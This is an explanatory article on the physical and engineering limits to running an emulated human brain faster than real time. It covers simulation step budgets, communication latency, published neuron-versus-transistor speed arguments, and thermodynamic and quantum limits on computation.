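# Physical limits on how much faster than real time an emulated brain could run

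## What it means for an emulated brain to run faster than real time

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain does. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the usual plan: scan the brain's structure, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on suitable hardware. They use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it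 would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would contain the memory.

Software can run faster than the thing it models, as a weather model must to produce a useful forecast. An emulation that computed ten seconds of brain activity in each second of outside time would do ten days of thinking in one day. Some writers have proposed speedups of a million, arguing that transistors switch about that much faster than neurons fire. The attainable speedup depends on what the computer has to calculate and in what order, which depends on how brains work.

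### Neurons, spikes and delays

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and sends out its own along a fibre called the axon. Each signal is a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, where an arriving spike pushes the receiving cell's voltage up or down a little. If enough upward pushes arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the receiving cell fires its own spike.

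The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains. He added the only other study he could find, of five female brains, and concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, makes about 7,000 synapses, and *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives a total of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom rounded up generously to 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses.

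Spikes travel slowly through the brain. According to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, axons that stay within the cortex are only 0.1 to 1 µm thick and mostly lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds conduction. The cortical model in *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* gives them a speed of 0.3 m/s and adds 0.5 ms for crossing the synapse, for an average delay of 0.80 ms. The fibres that join distant regions are thicker and faster. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) used electrodes on the surface of the brain in 74 epilepsy patients to stimulate one spot and time the response at another. Long-range fibres in adults carried signals at roughly 3 to 6 m/s, with typical latencies of 20 to 30 ms. A few axons are faster still, and *Distribution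 of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites 27 m/s in monkeys. It also notes that a 15 cm human fibre would have to reach 30 m/s to deliver a spike in 5 ms.

### What the computer does at each step

Most simulations are time-driven, meaning that they advance the whole network through biological time in small steps called timesteps. The simplest neuron model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, represents the voltage as a single number that decays towards a resting value, jumps when a spike arrives, and resets after it crosses the threshold.

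A large network has to be spread over many processors, which must send one another spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into four phases. First, each processor updates its own neurons and records which ones fired. Second, it packs those spikes into a buffer. Third, the processors exchange buffers. Fourth, each processor looks up the synapses that each incoming spike reaches and adds their weights to a queue for the receiving neurons, in the slot that matches the remaining delay.

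Biological delays make this easier. If no spike in the model can affect another neuron in less than 1 ms, a processor can safely compute 1 ms of activity before it needs spikes from the other processors. This shortest delay is the model's minimum synaptic delay, and the period a processor can compute alone is its lookahead. The cortical microcircuit, the field's standard test, allows very little lookahead. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran it with a timestep and minimum synaptic delay of 0.1 ms (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, 2021), so the processors must exchange spikes after every step.

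An event-driven simulation has no fixed timestep. It keeps a queue of coming spikes and jumps from one to the next, which works when a formula gives the neuron's state in between. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the cost of the two methods per second of biological time, for N neurons with p synapses each, firing F times a second, and a timestep dt:

- time-driven: c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p
- event-driven: (c_U + c_S + c_Q)·F·N·p

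Here c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron, c_P to transmit one spike, c_S to calculate when the next spike will come, and c_Q to manage the queue. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike a second and a timestep of 0.1 ms, a time-driven neuron needs 10,000 updates a second. An event-driven neuron also needs 10,000, one for each spike it receives, so the two methods require about the same amount of computation.

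Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to save a couple of orders of magnitude. The conflict comes mostly from different baselines. Their time-driven simulation recalculates every synapse every 0.1 ms, so a synapse used once a second gets 10,000 updates when one would be enough, while the formula above counts a synapse only when a spike crosses it. They also warn that the saving shrinks in large, dense networks with high firing rates. In either case, event-driven methods reduce the amount of arithmetic, but a neuron's next spike still depends on the spikes that reached it before.

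### How much detail, and how short a step

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, so the 2008 roadmap listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules to quantum states. For levels 3 to 10, it estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Answers to an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap centred on levels 4 to 6.

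| Roadmap level | Items to update | Timesteps per biological second | FLOPS at real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 9. Distribution of protein complexes | 10²¹ states | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

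At level 4 each neuron is a point with no shape. Level 5 divides it into compartments, short lengths of fibre that each have their own voltage and ion channels (the pores that let current through the membrane), and level 6 adds the chemistry inside each compartment. The roadmap's estimates of the computing needed at these levels are order-of-magnitude guesses. It prints 10¹⁸ operations a second for level 4, but its own factors, 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, multiply to 10¹⁹. Later summaries, such as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, repeat the 10¹⁸ figure.

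The computation required depends heavily on the choice of neuron model. According to counts reproduced in the roadmap, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 operations per millisecond of biological time. The Izhikevich model, which reproduces many more firing patterns, takes 13. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the ion channels themselves, takes 1,200, and roughly that many again for every compartment. The roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, one for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations, which would reduce the level 5 figure by more than three orders of magnitude. This range supports their description of the hardware requirement as "radically uncertain".

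Sandberg and Bostrom derived the length of the timestep from biology. They thought it prudent to use a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms to capture the timing of spikes. Ion channels open in about 0.1 ms, and a model that follows individual channels and enzymes needs steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than that. Current practice is stricter than the roadmap's level 4. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2026) note in *Constructive community race*, their review of the microcircuit benchmark, that time-driven simulations of the circuit update at least every 0.1 ms, even for point neurons.

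The timestep column matters more for speed than the FLOPS column. Going from level 5 to level 6 multiplies the arithmetic by a thousand but leaves the number of steps unchanged, so in principle a thousand times as much hardware could do the extra work in the same time. Simulating single molecules shortens the step to a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s). To keep up with real time, the machine would have to finish each step in a femtosecond, and one clock cycle of a 3 GHz processor takes about 330,000 times as long. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular simulation to help set the parameters of coarser models, not to run the emulation. Any serious discussion of fast emulations therefore assumes that something like levels 4 to 6 is detailed enough.

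### Speed factor and step budget

The speed factor is the number of seconds of brain activity that a simulation computes per second of outside time, so a simulation at 10× runs ten times faster than real time. Specialists more often report the reciprocal, called the real-time factor, which is 0.1 for the same simulation. A lower real-time factor means a faster simulation.

Two terms are easy to misread. Kurth and colleagues use "sub-realtime performance" for a real-time factor below 1, which means the simulation finishes in less time than the brain would take, although the phrase sounds slow. Senk and colleagues use "speedup" only for the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many, whereas Schöfmann and colleagues use it for the speed factor, as in their record of 22.7× for the microcircuit.

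Dividing the timestep by the speed factor gives the step budget, the outside time available to compute one step and communicate its results. For a timestep of 0.1 ms:

| Speed factor | Real-time factor | Step budget | Outside time per simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 100 µs | 1 year |
| 10× | 0.1 | 10 µs | 37 days |
| 100× | 0.01 | 1 µs | 3.7 days |
| 1,000× | 0.001 | 100 ns | 8.8 hours |
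| 1,000,000× | 0.000001 | 0.1 ns | 32 seconds |

At a million times real time, the computer would have to finish each timestep for every neuron in the brain in less than a third of one 3 GHz clock cycle. A longer timestep or lookahead would increase the available time in proportion.

Messages take up much of the time available for each step. Latency is the time even a small message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Adding parallel cables increases bandwidth but does not reduce latency. Senk and colleagues count about 2.47 million spikes from the microcircuit in ten seconds of biological time, or about 25 per step. At four bytes a spike, that is 100 bytes per step. Even at 100× real time, the traffic would be 0.1 gigabytes a second, under 1 per cent of what a 100-gigabit link can carry. Latency is the tighter limit, because each step at 100× must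 finish within 1 µs. Senk and colleagues put latency at 5 µs for an older InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers, and 0.5 µs for a modern one. A whole brain has about a million times as many neurons as the microcircuit, so bandwidth becomes a serious constraint there as well.

Fixed delays also arise inside a single machine. Senk and colleagues cite a measurement showing that a graphics processor needs at least 2.5 µs to launch each piece of work. One widely used simulator launches four per timestep, so the launches alone take at least 10 µs per timestep, which caps the speed factor at about 10×.

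### Why more processors do not simply mean more speed

Weak scaling means adding processors to handle a larger problem, so that twice as many processors simulate twice as much brain tissue, ideally in the same time. Strong scaling means adding processors to finish the same problem sooner. Speeding up the emulation of a given brain requires strong scaling, because the brain's size is fixed. Strong scaling is harder because each processor has less to compute between messages, while the messages take just as long. Schöfmann and colleagues found that doubling the number of chips made their simulation slower.

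Even weak scaling falls short in practice. *NeuroRing* (2026) describes a simulator built from reconfigurable chips linked in a ring. When the network grew from a quarter of its full size to full size, with hardware increased in proportion, the real-time factor rose from 0.52 to 0.83 when it should have stayed constant. The paper attributes the slowdown to a lower clock frequency and communication between chips.

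Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the ceiling on strong scaling. If a fraction s of a job must run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, the job runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as on one processor. Take a model whose 0.1 ms step needs 100 µs on a single processor, which is exactly real time, and suppose that 5 µs of this is sequential. A hundred processors cut the other 95 µs to 0.95 µs. The step now takes 5.95 µs and the speed factor is 16.8×. With a million processors it is 20×, and no further number will raise it, since the 5 µs remain. To reach 1,000× the sequential part would have to shrink below 0.1 µs. The law is also optimistic, because it treats that part as constant, and coordinating more processors usually takes longer.

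Evidence on how far the step budget can shrink comes from component speeds, fundamental physics, the structure of neural models, the industrial record, benchmark runs, analog and other unconventional hardware, and calculations of power and heat.

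## The argument from component speeds: neurons against transistors

The proposed millionfold speedup comes from comparing neurons with transistors. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. Advocates take this ratio as a guide to how much faster an emulation could think.

### Versions of the argument

Keith Henson, a space-settlement advocate with a background in electronics, gives the shortest version of the argument in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Brains have no clock, but he infers from human reaction times that they work at the equivalent of about 200 Hz. A computer running at 200 MHz is a million times faster, and since 200 MHz is slow for modern hardware, he thinks the limit may be a hundred times higher. He credits Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) with an early description of the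 result, a million years of science and engineering in one year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "speed superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a system that does what a human mind does, only faster. His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000× real time, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at 1,000,000× it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (quoted in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). Bostrom assumes both speedups and does not derive them.

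Bostrom's component figures appear elsewhere in the chapter, in a list of hardware advantages that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons peak at about 200 Hz and a microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. Axons carry signals at 120 m/s or less, against 300 million m/s for light, a ratio of 2.5 million. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* gives this ratio as about two million. Bostrom also observes that neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential operations. At a million times real time, a 2 GHz processor has 2,000 cycles in which to reproduce one second of thought. If that second contains only a hundred sequential operations, each can take 20 cycles.

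Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, used the millionfold figure in his early work. He and Nate Soares now use a lower one in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that transistors switch billions of times a second and that the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second. They argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike.

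### Hanson's derivation

The economist Robin Hanson develops the argument most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. In the chapter *Scales*, he estimates their "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which the cost of running an em is still nearly proportional to its speed. Above that speed, the cost rises more steeply. To run faster, an emulated neuron has to both compute its signals and send them faster, and Hanson estimates a limit for each.

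Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 m/s, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million m/s. Circuit board signals are therefore between a little over one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay is the limiting factor, the maximum speedup of an emulated brain lies in that range, provided the hardware is the same size as a brain. The maximum is inversely proportional to the hardware's width, so it would be a hundred times lower for a machine a hundred times as wide as a brain.

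For the computation, Hanson takes 20 ms as the least time a real neuron usually needs to react. The fastest electronic circuits he could cite switch in 1.5 picoseconds (1.5 × 10⁻¹² s), more than 10 billion times faster. A program that emulates a neuron will need many circuit cycles for each firing, so he supposes that it needs 10,000:

- time per emulated firing: 10,000 × 1.5 ps = 15 ns
- speed factor: 20 ms / 15 ns ≈ 1.3 million

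Hanson argues that quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, so speedups of at least a million "seem feasible". He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make such fast circuits profitable. Otherwise, the top cheap speed is lower. In his scenario, a typical em runs at only 1,000×, for economic reasons.

| Version | Brain | Electronics | Allowance for computation | Speed factor |
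|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henson | 200 Hz | 200 MHz | none | 1 million |
| Bostrom (component ratio only) | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | none | 10 million |
| Hanson, signals | 0.5–120 m/s | 150 million m/s | none | 1–300 million |
| Hanson, computation | 20 ms | 1.5 ps | 10,000 cycles per firing | 1.3 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 100 Hz | about 1 GHz | 1,000 operations in series per spike | 10,000 |

Henson and Hanson both arrive at a millionfold speedup, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure because Henson picked a modest clock rate and Hanson picked 10,000 cycles as an example. If Hanson had picked a million cycles, the same calculation would have given 13,000×.

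### Cycles, memory and shared processors

Hanson's second calculation leaves out some things that a real machine has to do. A fuller version is

speed factor = T / (m·n·t + d)

where T is the stretch of biological time to compute, n the number of clock cycles that one neuron needs in sequence, t the length of a cycle, m the number of neurons that one processor handles in turn, and d the time the processor spends waiting for memory and messages. Hanson's figures are T = 20 ms, n = 10,000 and t = 1.5 ps. He gives every neuron its own processor, so m is 1, and he treats signal delay as a separate limit, so d is zero.

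A simulation cannot cover the 20 ms in a single step, because spikes keep arriving during that time and their timing affects what the neuron does. At the usual timestep of 0.1 ms, 20 ms takes 200 consecutive steps, so Hanson's allowance of 10,000 cycles per firing amounts to 50 cycles per step. By the operation counts in the 2008 roadmap, that is plenty for an integrate-and-fire neuron, which takes about 100 operations over 20 ms, or an Izhikevich neuron, which takes 260. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with a single compartment takes 24,000, which fits into 10,000 cycles only if the hardware does several operations at once within each step. The allowance is therefore reasonable for a point neuron and tight for a more detailed one.

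The 1.5 ps figure is harder to defend. It is the switching time of an exceptionally fast circuit, and engineers do not build large computers out of such circuits. A 3 GHz processor's clock cycle lasts 333 ps, over 200 times as long, because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and the wires between them during each cycle. Using that cycle time in Hanson's calculation reduces the speedup from 1.3 million× to 6,000×. A 5 GHz clock gives 10,000×, and clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s.

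Even a realistic clock rate overstates how quickly a chip does useful work. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that a clock cycle does not correspond to any useful piece of computation. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor for AI work with a clock of 1.41 GHz. Reading from or writing to its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory close to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 cycles, and the next cache takes 200 to 350. With other overheads included, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 µs, or over 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 µs.

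A read from the A100's nearest cache takes 30 cycles, or 21 ns, which is longer than the 15 ns Hanson allows for an entire firing. If each 0.1 ms timestep required just one matrix multiplication, the minimum of 4.5 µs would limit the simulation to 22 times real time.

Erdil was writing about language models, and only part of his argument applies to emulations. He estimated that on early 2024 hardware, a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer needs 20 ms for each token (a word or piece of a word), or 50 tokens a second. He prefers to compare minds by total operations per second, but that measure doesn't determine how fast one emulation runs, because a machine can do many operations in parallel and still take a long time over each step. His point about latency does apply, because an emulation must finish each step before it starts the next.

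One reply in the discussion under the post applies the same objection to neurons. It argues that the interval between a neuron's spikes does not match the timescale of useful thinking either, so both sides of the ratio are equally imprecise. This is a fair criticism of the ratio when it is applied to a language model, because nobody knows how many of the model's operations equal one human thought. An emulation avoids the problem because it reproduces the brain's activity spike by spike, so if every spike comes a thousand times sooner, every thought does too.

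Sharing processors reduces speed even more than memory delays do. In the ratio argument, each neuron has its own circuit, whereas in ordinary simulations each processor updates many neurons in turn. If a million processor cores simulated a human brain, each core would have to update 86,000 neurons, one at a time. Even if an update took a single cycle, which is far too optimistic, each timestep would take 29 µs at 3 GHz, for a speed factor of 3.5×.

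The table below shows how Hanson's figure of one million changes under different assumptions. The last row uses the same 50 cycles per step and adds 0.5 µs after every step for a message over a modern supercomputer network.

| Assumptions | Biological time | Time to compute it | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's own | 20 ms | 15 ns | 1.3 million |
| 3 GHz clock | 20 ms | 3.3 µs | 6,000 |
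| 3 GHz clock, 1,000 neurons per processor | 20 ms | 3.3 ms | 6 |
| 3 GHz clock, one neuron per processor, one message per step | 0.1 ms | 0.52 µs | 190 |

### The reply from purpose-built hardware

Defenders of the argument reply that it concerns physical limits, not ordinary computers running ordinary programs. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that their comparison "is not meant to be a prediction" of what a full simulation of a neuron would require. They use today's transistors to set a lower bound on what physics permits.

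To explain the bound, they describe a toy brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent at each moment. Some transistors store the current pattern, and fixed wiring computes the next one. Such a device would run at transistor speed. They accept that it probably could not do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and fixed wiring cannot learn. They allow a thousand operations for the missing detail in the spike itself. Deciding whether to fire is a separate computation, and they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in series. However, they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take.

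A neuron may well perform far more than a thousand operations, but only those done in series add time, since the rest can run in parallel on more transistors. This answers the objection that neurons are too complicated for the estimate. It does not answer Erdil's objection, because waiting for memory also happens in series and a count of transistor flips omits it. The fixed wiring of the toy brain would avoid most of those waits, but an emulation has to store synapse strengths and change them as it learns.

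Yudkowsky and Soares are less cautious in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, where they write that a superintelligent machine would probably outpace human thought by a factor of 10,000 or more, even on today's computers. The transistor comparison cannot support this forecast, because today's computers have caches, shared processors and networks. An AI that did not copy the brain might need fewer steps to reach the same conclusion, but an emulation has to follow the brain's steps.

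A commenter under Erdil's post who works on AI chips described purpose-built hardware that gives every connection in a network its own multiply-accumulate unit, a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has the equivalent of about 564,000 such units, so a language model with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The engineer estimated that the model on this hardware would run one to two million times faster than a brain, if the brain's own rate is 1 to 2 kHz. By the same arithmetic, the brain's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses would need as much silicon as about 270 million H100s, without allowing for learning or the detail inside neurons.

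Another participant pointed out that signals take time to cross a large chip. A single chip with 10¹⁵ units would cover about 2 square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. A clock that kept the whole chip in step would be only about 300 times faster than a 1 kHz brain. The engineer proposed dividing the work among some 10,000 chips with optical links, each with its own fast clock. Messages between distant chips would still take as long as before, however, and the emulation would have to wait for them. The engineer also expected nobody to build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power.

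A third commenter defended the comparison by citing heat output. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre of chip. If the chip is 1 mm thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, against about 0.01 for the brain, a gap of 100,000. The commenter reasoned that silicon could run the brain's computations at much higher power, and that chip designers usually use extra power for a faster clock. Chips can indeed shed heat much faster than brain tissue can, but treating the gap as a speed factor assumes that silicon does as much neural computation per joule as the brain. If silicon used a thousand times more energy for the same work, the factor would fall from 100,000 to 100.

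### What the ratio can establish

The component ratio is good evidence against the view that human thought already runs close to the fastest speed physics allows. Electronic signals travel at least a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. None of the objections closes these gaps. A designer who had unlimited silicon and gave each neuron its own circuit, with memory beside it, could exploit a large part of them, although nobody has shown how large.

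Calculating a speed factor for an actual machine also requires values for n, m and d, which depend on the neuron model, the amount of hardware and the layout of the machine. These values can't be found by comparing a neuron with a transistor. The ratio also matters little once waiting takes up most of each step. In the 190× case above, the message takes 0.5 µs of every 0.52 µs step, so even infinitely fast transistors would raise the speed only to 200×.

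## Limits derived from fundamental physics

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* lists three limits that apply to every possible computer. Relativity forbids signals faster than light. Statistical mechanics requires a machine that erases information to give off heat. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a machine can perform with a given amount of energy. The limits on heat and energy hold for a machine of any size and layout, so they are the most general limits on how fast an emulation could run.

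### Heat from erased information

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

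kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out from a 0 which of the three went in.

An emulation that erases N bits per second of brain time and runs at speed factor S therefore needs at least N × S × kT ln 2 watts. If N is 10²⁰, the minimum is 0.29 W at 1× and 290 kW at 1,000,000×. Nobody knows the right value of N, and the answer is proportional to it:

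| Bits erased per second of brain time | Basis | 1× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | one bit per spike | 0.29 nW | 0.29 µW | 0.29 mW |
| 10¹⁵ | one bit per synapse per second | 2.9 µW | 2.9 mW | 2.9 W |
| 10²⁰ | the example above | 0.29 W | 290 W | 290 kW |
| 10²² | the most a 20 W brain could erase | 29 W | 29 kW | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ | roadmap level 6, one bit per operation | 29 kW | 29 MW | 29 GW |

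The lowest figure comes from Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He cites a study of a simple neuron model in which a network lost about one bit per neuron with each spike, and he assumes 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second. The 10²² figure comes from interviews by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for a study of the brain's computing power. Dividing the brain's 20 W by kT ln 2 at body temperature gives 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, which the interviewers rounded up. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel accepted this as a firm upper limit and expected the true number to be much lower. The last row favours the computer because it counts one erased bit per operation, whereas adding two 32-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases 32.

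Power rises in proportion to speed, but the energy per second of brain time stays the same. In the example it is 0.29 J at any speed factor, so Landauer's principle gives no reason to prefer a slow emulation. Cooling the computer does not help much either, at least on Earth, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, which takes at least as much energy as the colder circuits save.

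Real chips dissipate far more energy than the minimum. Reilly and Lloyd estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) that a 5 nm transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ J per irreversible operation, roughly 35,000 times kT ln 2. At that rate, the example would need 10 kW to run at real-time speed and 10 GW to run 1,000,000 times faster. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute said that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude above the minimum. The two figures probably differ because one useful operation in a computer switches many transistors and charges the wires between them.

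### Energy, speed and memory

A machine also needs energy to change state quickly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible level takes at least h/4E to reach a completely distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. A system that alternates between two such states can therefore switch up to 6 × 10³³ times a second for each joule it holds. The maximum is half that for a long sequence of different states, which is closer to a computation. The machine has to contain this energy but does not have to turn it into heat. An emulation that takes 10²⁰ operations per second of brain time would need only 33 billionths of a joule to run at 1,000,000×.

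Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit decades earlier, in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He converted a computer's whole mass into energy with E = mc² and divided by h, which gave at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. He called this a conjecture. His formula lets a processor's speed increase with its mass without limit, but *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) showed that this cannot hold for a processor that does one operation at a time. A signal has to cross the processor during each operation, so a faster processor must be smaller, and a heavy enough processor of that size would collapse into a black hole. Such a processor can therefore do at most about 10⁴³ operations a second, whatever its mass. Even if each 0.1 ms timestep needed a million operations in a row, this would allow a speed factor of 10³³.

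The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For 1 kg of matter in a sphere 10 cm in radius, this is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The roadmap's level 6 tracks 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, or 3 × 10¹⁹ bits at 32 bits each. The bound matters for speed because a smaller computer has shorter delays, but it would let a 1 kg computer with that much memory shrink to far less than the size of a proton. Engineering will stop the shrinking long before that.

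Communication also requires a minimum power. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives the Pendry bound, under which sending a billion bits a second takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ W. The minimum for each channel rises with the square of its bit rate. If 86 billion neurons fire once a second and each spike takes four bytes, an emulation running at 1,000,000× real time generates about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits a second. A single channel would need at least 760 W to carry them. Splitting them evenly across a million parallel channels would reduce the minimum to less than a milliwatt in total.

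In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd combined several of these limits in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of 1 kg and a volume of one litre. He calculated that it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To do so, it would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at nearly a billion degrees. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require the laptop to give off 4 × 10²⁶ W, about as much as the Sun. Lloyd's version in ordinary matter, which stores one bit per atom and uses the forces between electrons and nuclei for its logic, could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

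The table applies these limits to an emulation that takes 10²⁰ operations per second of brain time.

| Limit | Machine | Highest speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, one bit erased per operation | uses 100 MW | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Margolus-Levitin | holds 1 J of usable energy | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 1 kg | 10²⁰ |
| Bremermann | 1 kg | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Lloyd, ultimate laptop | 1 kg | 5 × 10³⁰ |

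Heat is by far the tightest of these limits. The energy-based limits are also less strict than they look. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that completes a long series of logic operations in roughly the minimum time that the Margolus-Levitin theorem sets for a single bit flip. The theorem still holds, because the computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states along the way. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that deriving a true limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals travel.

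### Reversible computing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Each of its gates would have to be reversible, meaning that the gate's inputs can be worked out from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. With suitable inputs it can compute AND and NOT, which are enough for any computation.

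Intermediate results, however, pile up in memory. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, published a solution in 1973. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards until every intermediate result has returned to its starting value. Riedel said that an efficient version makes a large computation at most two or three times slower and needs only modestly more memory.

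The hardware must waste little energy as well. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the supply voltage abruptly, which wastes ½CV² each time, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. A circuit that engineers call adiabatic raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the energy to the supply. If the rise takes a time τ, much longer than RC, the loss is about

(RC/τ) × CV²

where R is the circuit's resistance. Halving τ doubles the loss. A machine that runs twice as fast thus loses twice as much energy per operation and performs twice as many operations a second, so its power use quadruples.

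This penalty is large for fast emulations. The table compares a hypothetical reversible machine with an ideal irreversible machine that erases one bit per operation. The reversible machine performs 10²⁰ operations per second of brain time and, at real-time speed (1×), dissipates a thousandth of kT ln 2 per operation.

| Speed factor | Irreversible, at Landauer's minimum | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
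| 1× | 0.29 W | 0.29 mW |
| 1,000× | 290 W | 290 W |
| 1,000,000× | 290 kW | 290 MW |

Given enough hardware, 290 W could power one emulation at 1,000× or a million at 1× on such machines. The million slow emulations would do a thousand times as much thinking in total, so reversible computing favours large populations of slow minds. Extra hardware does not remove the penalty for a single fast emulation, because each timestep has to wait for the one before it and slower gates make every step longer.

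In *The physics of information processing superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) examined "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers. One of his designs, Zeus, is a 9,000 km sphere of diamond-like material that consists mainly of reversible circuits and molecular memory. Communication links take up more than 99.9 per cent of the space, although only 1 per cent of the connections are long-range.

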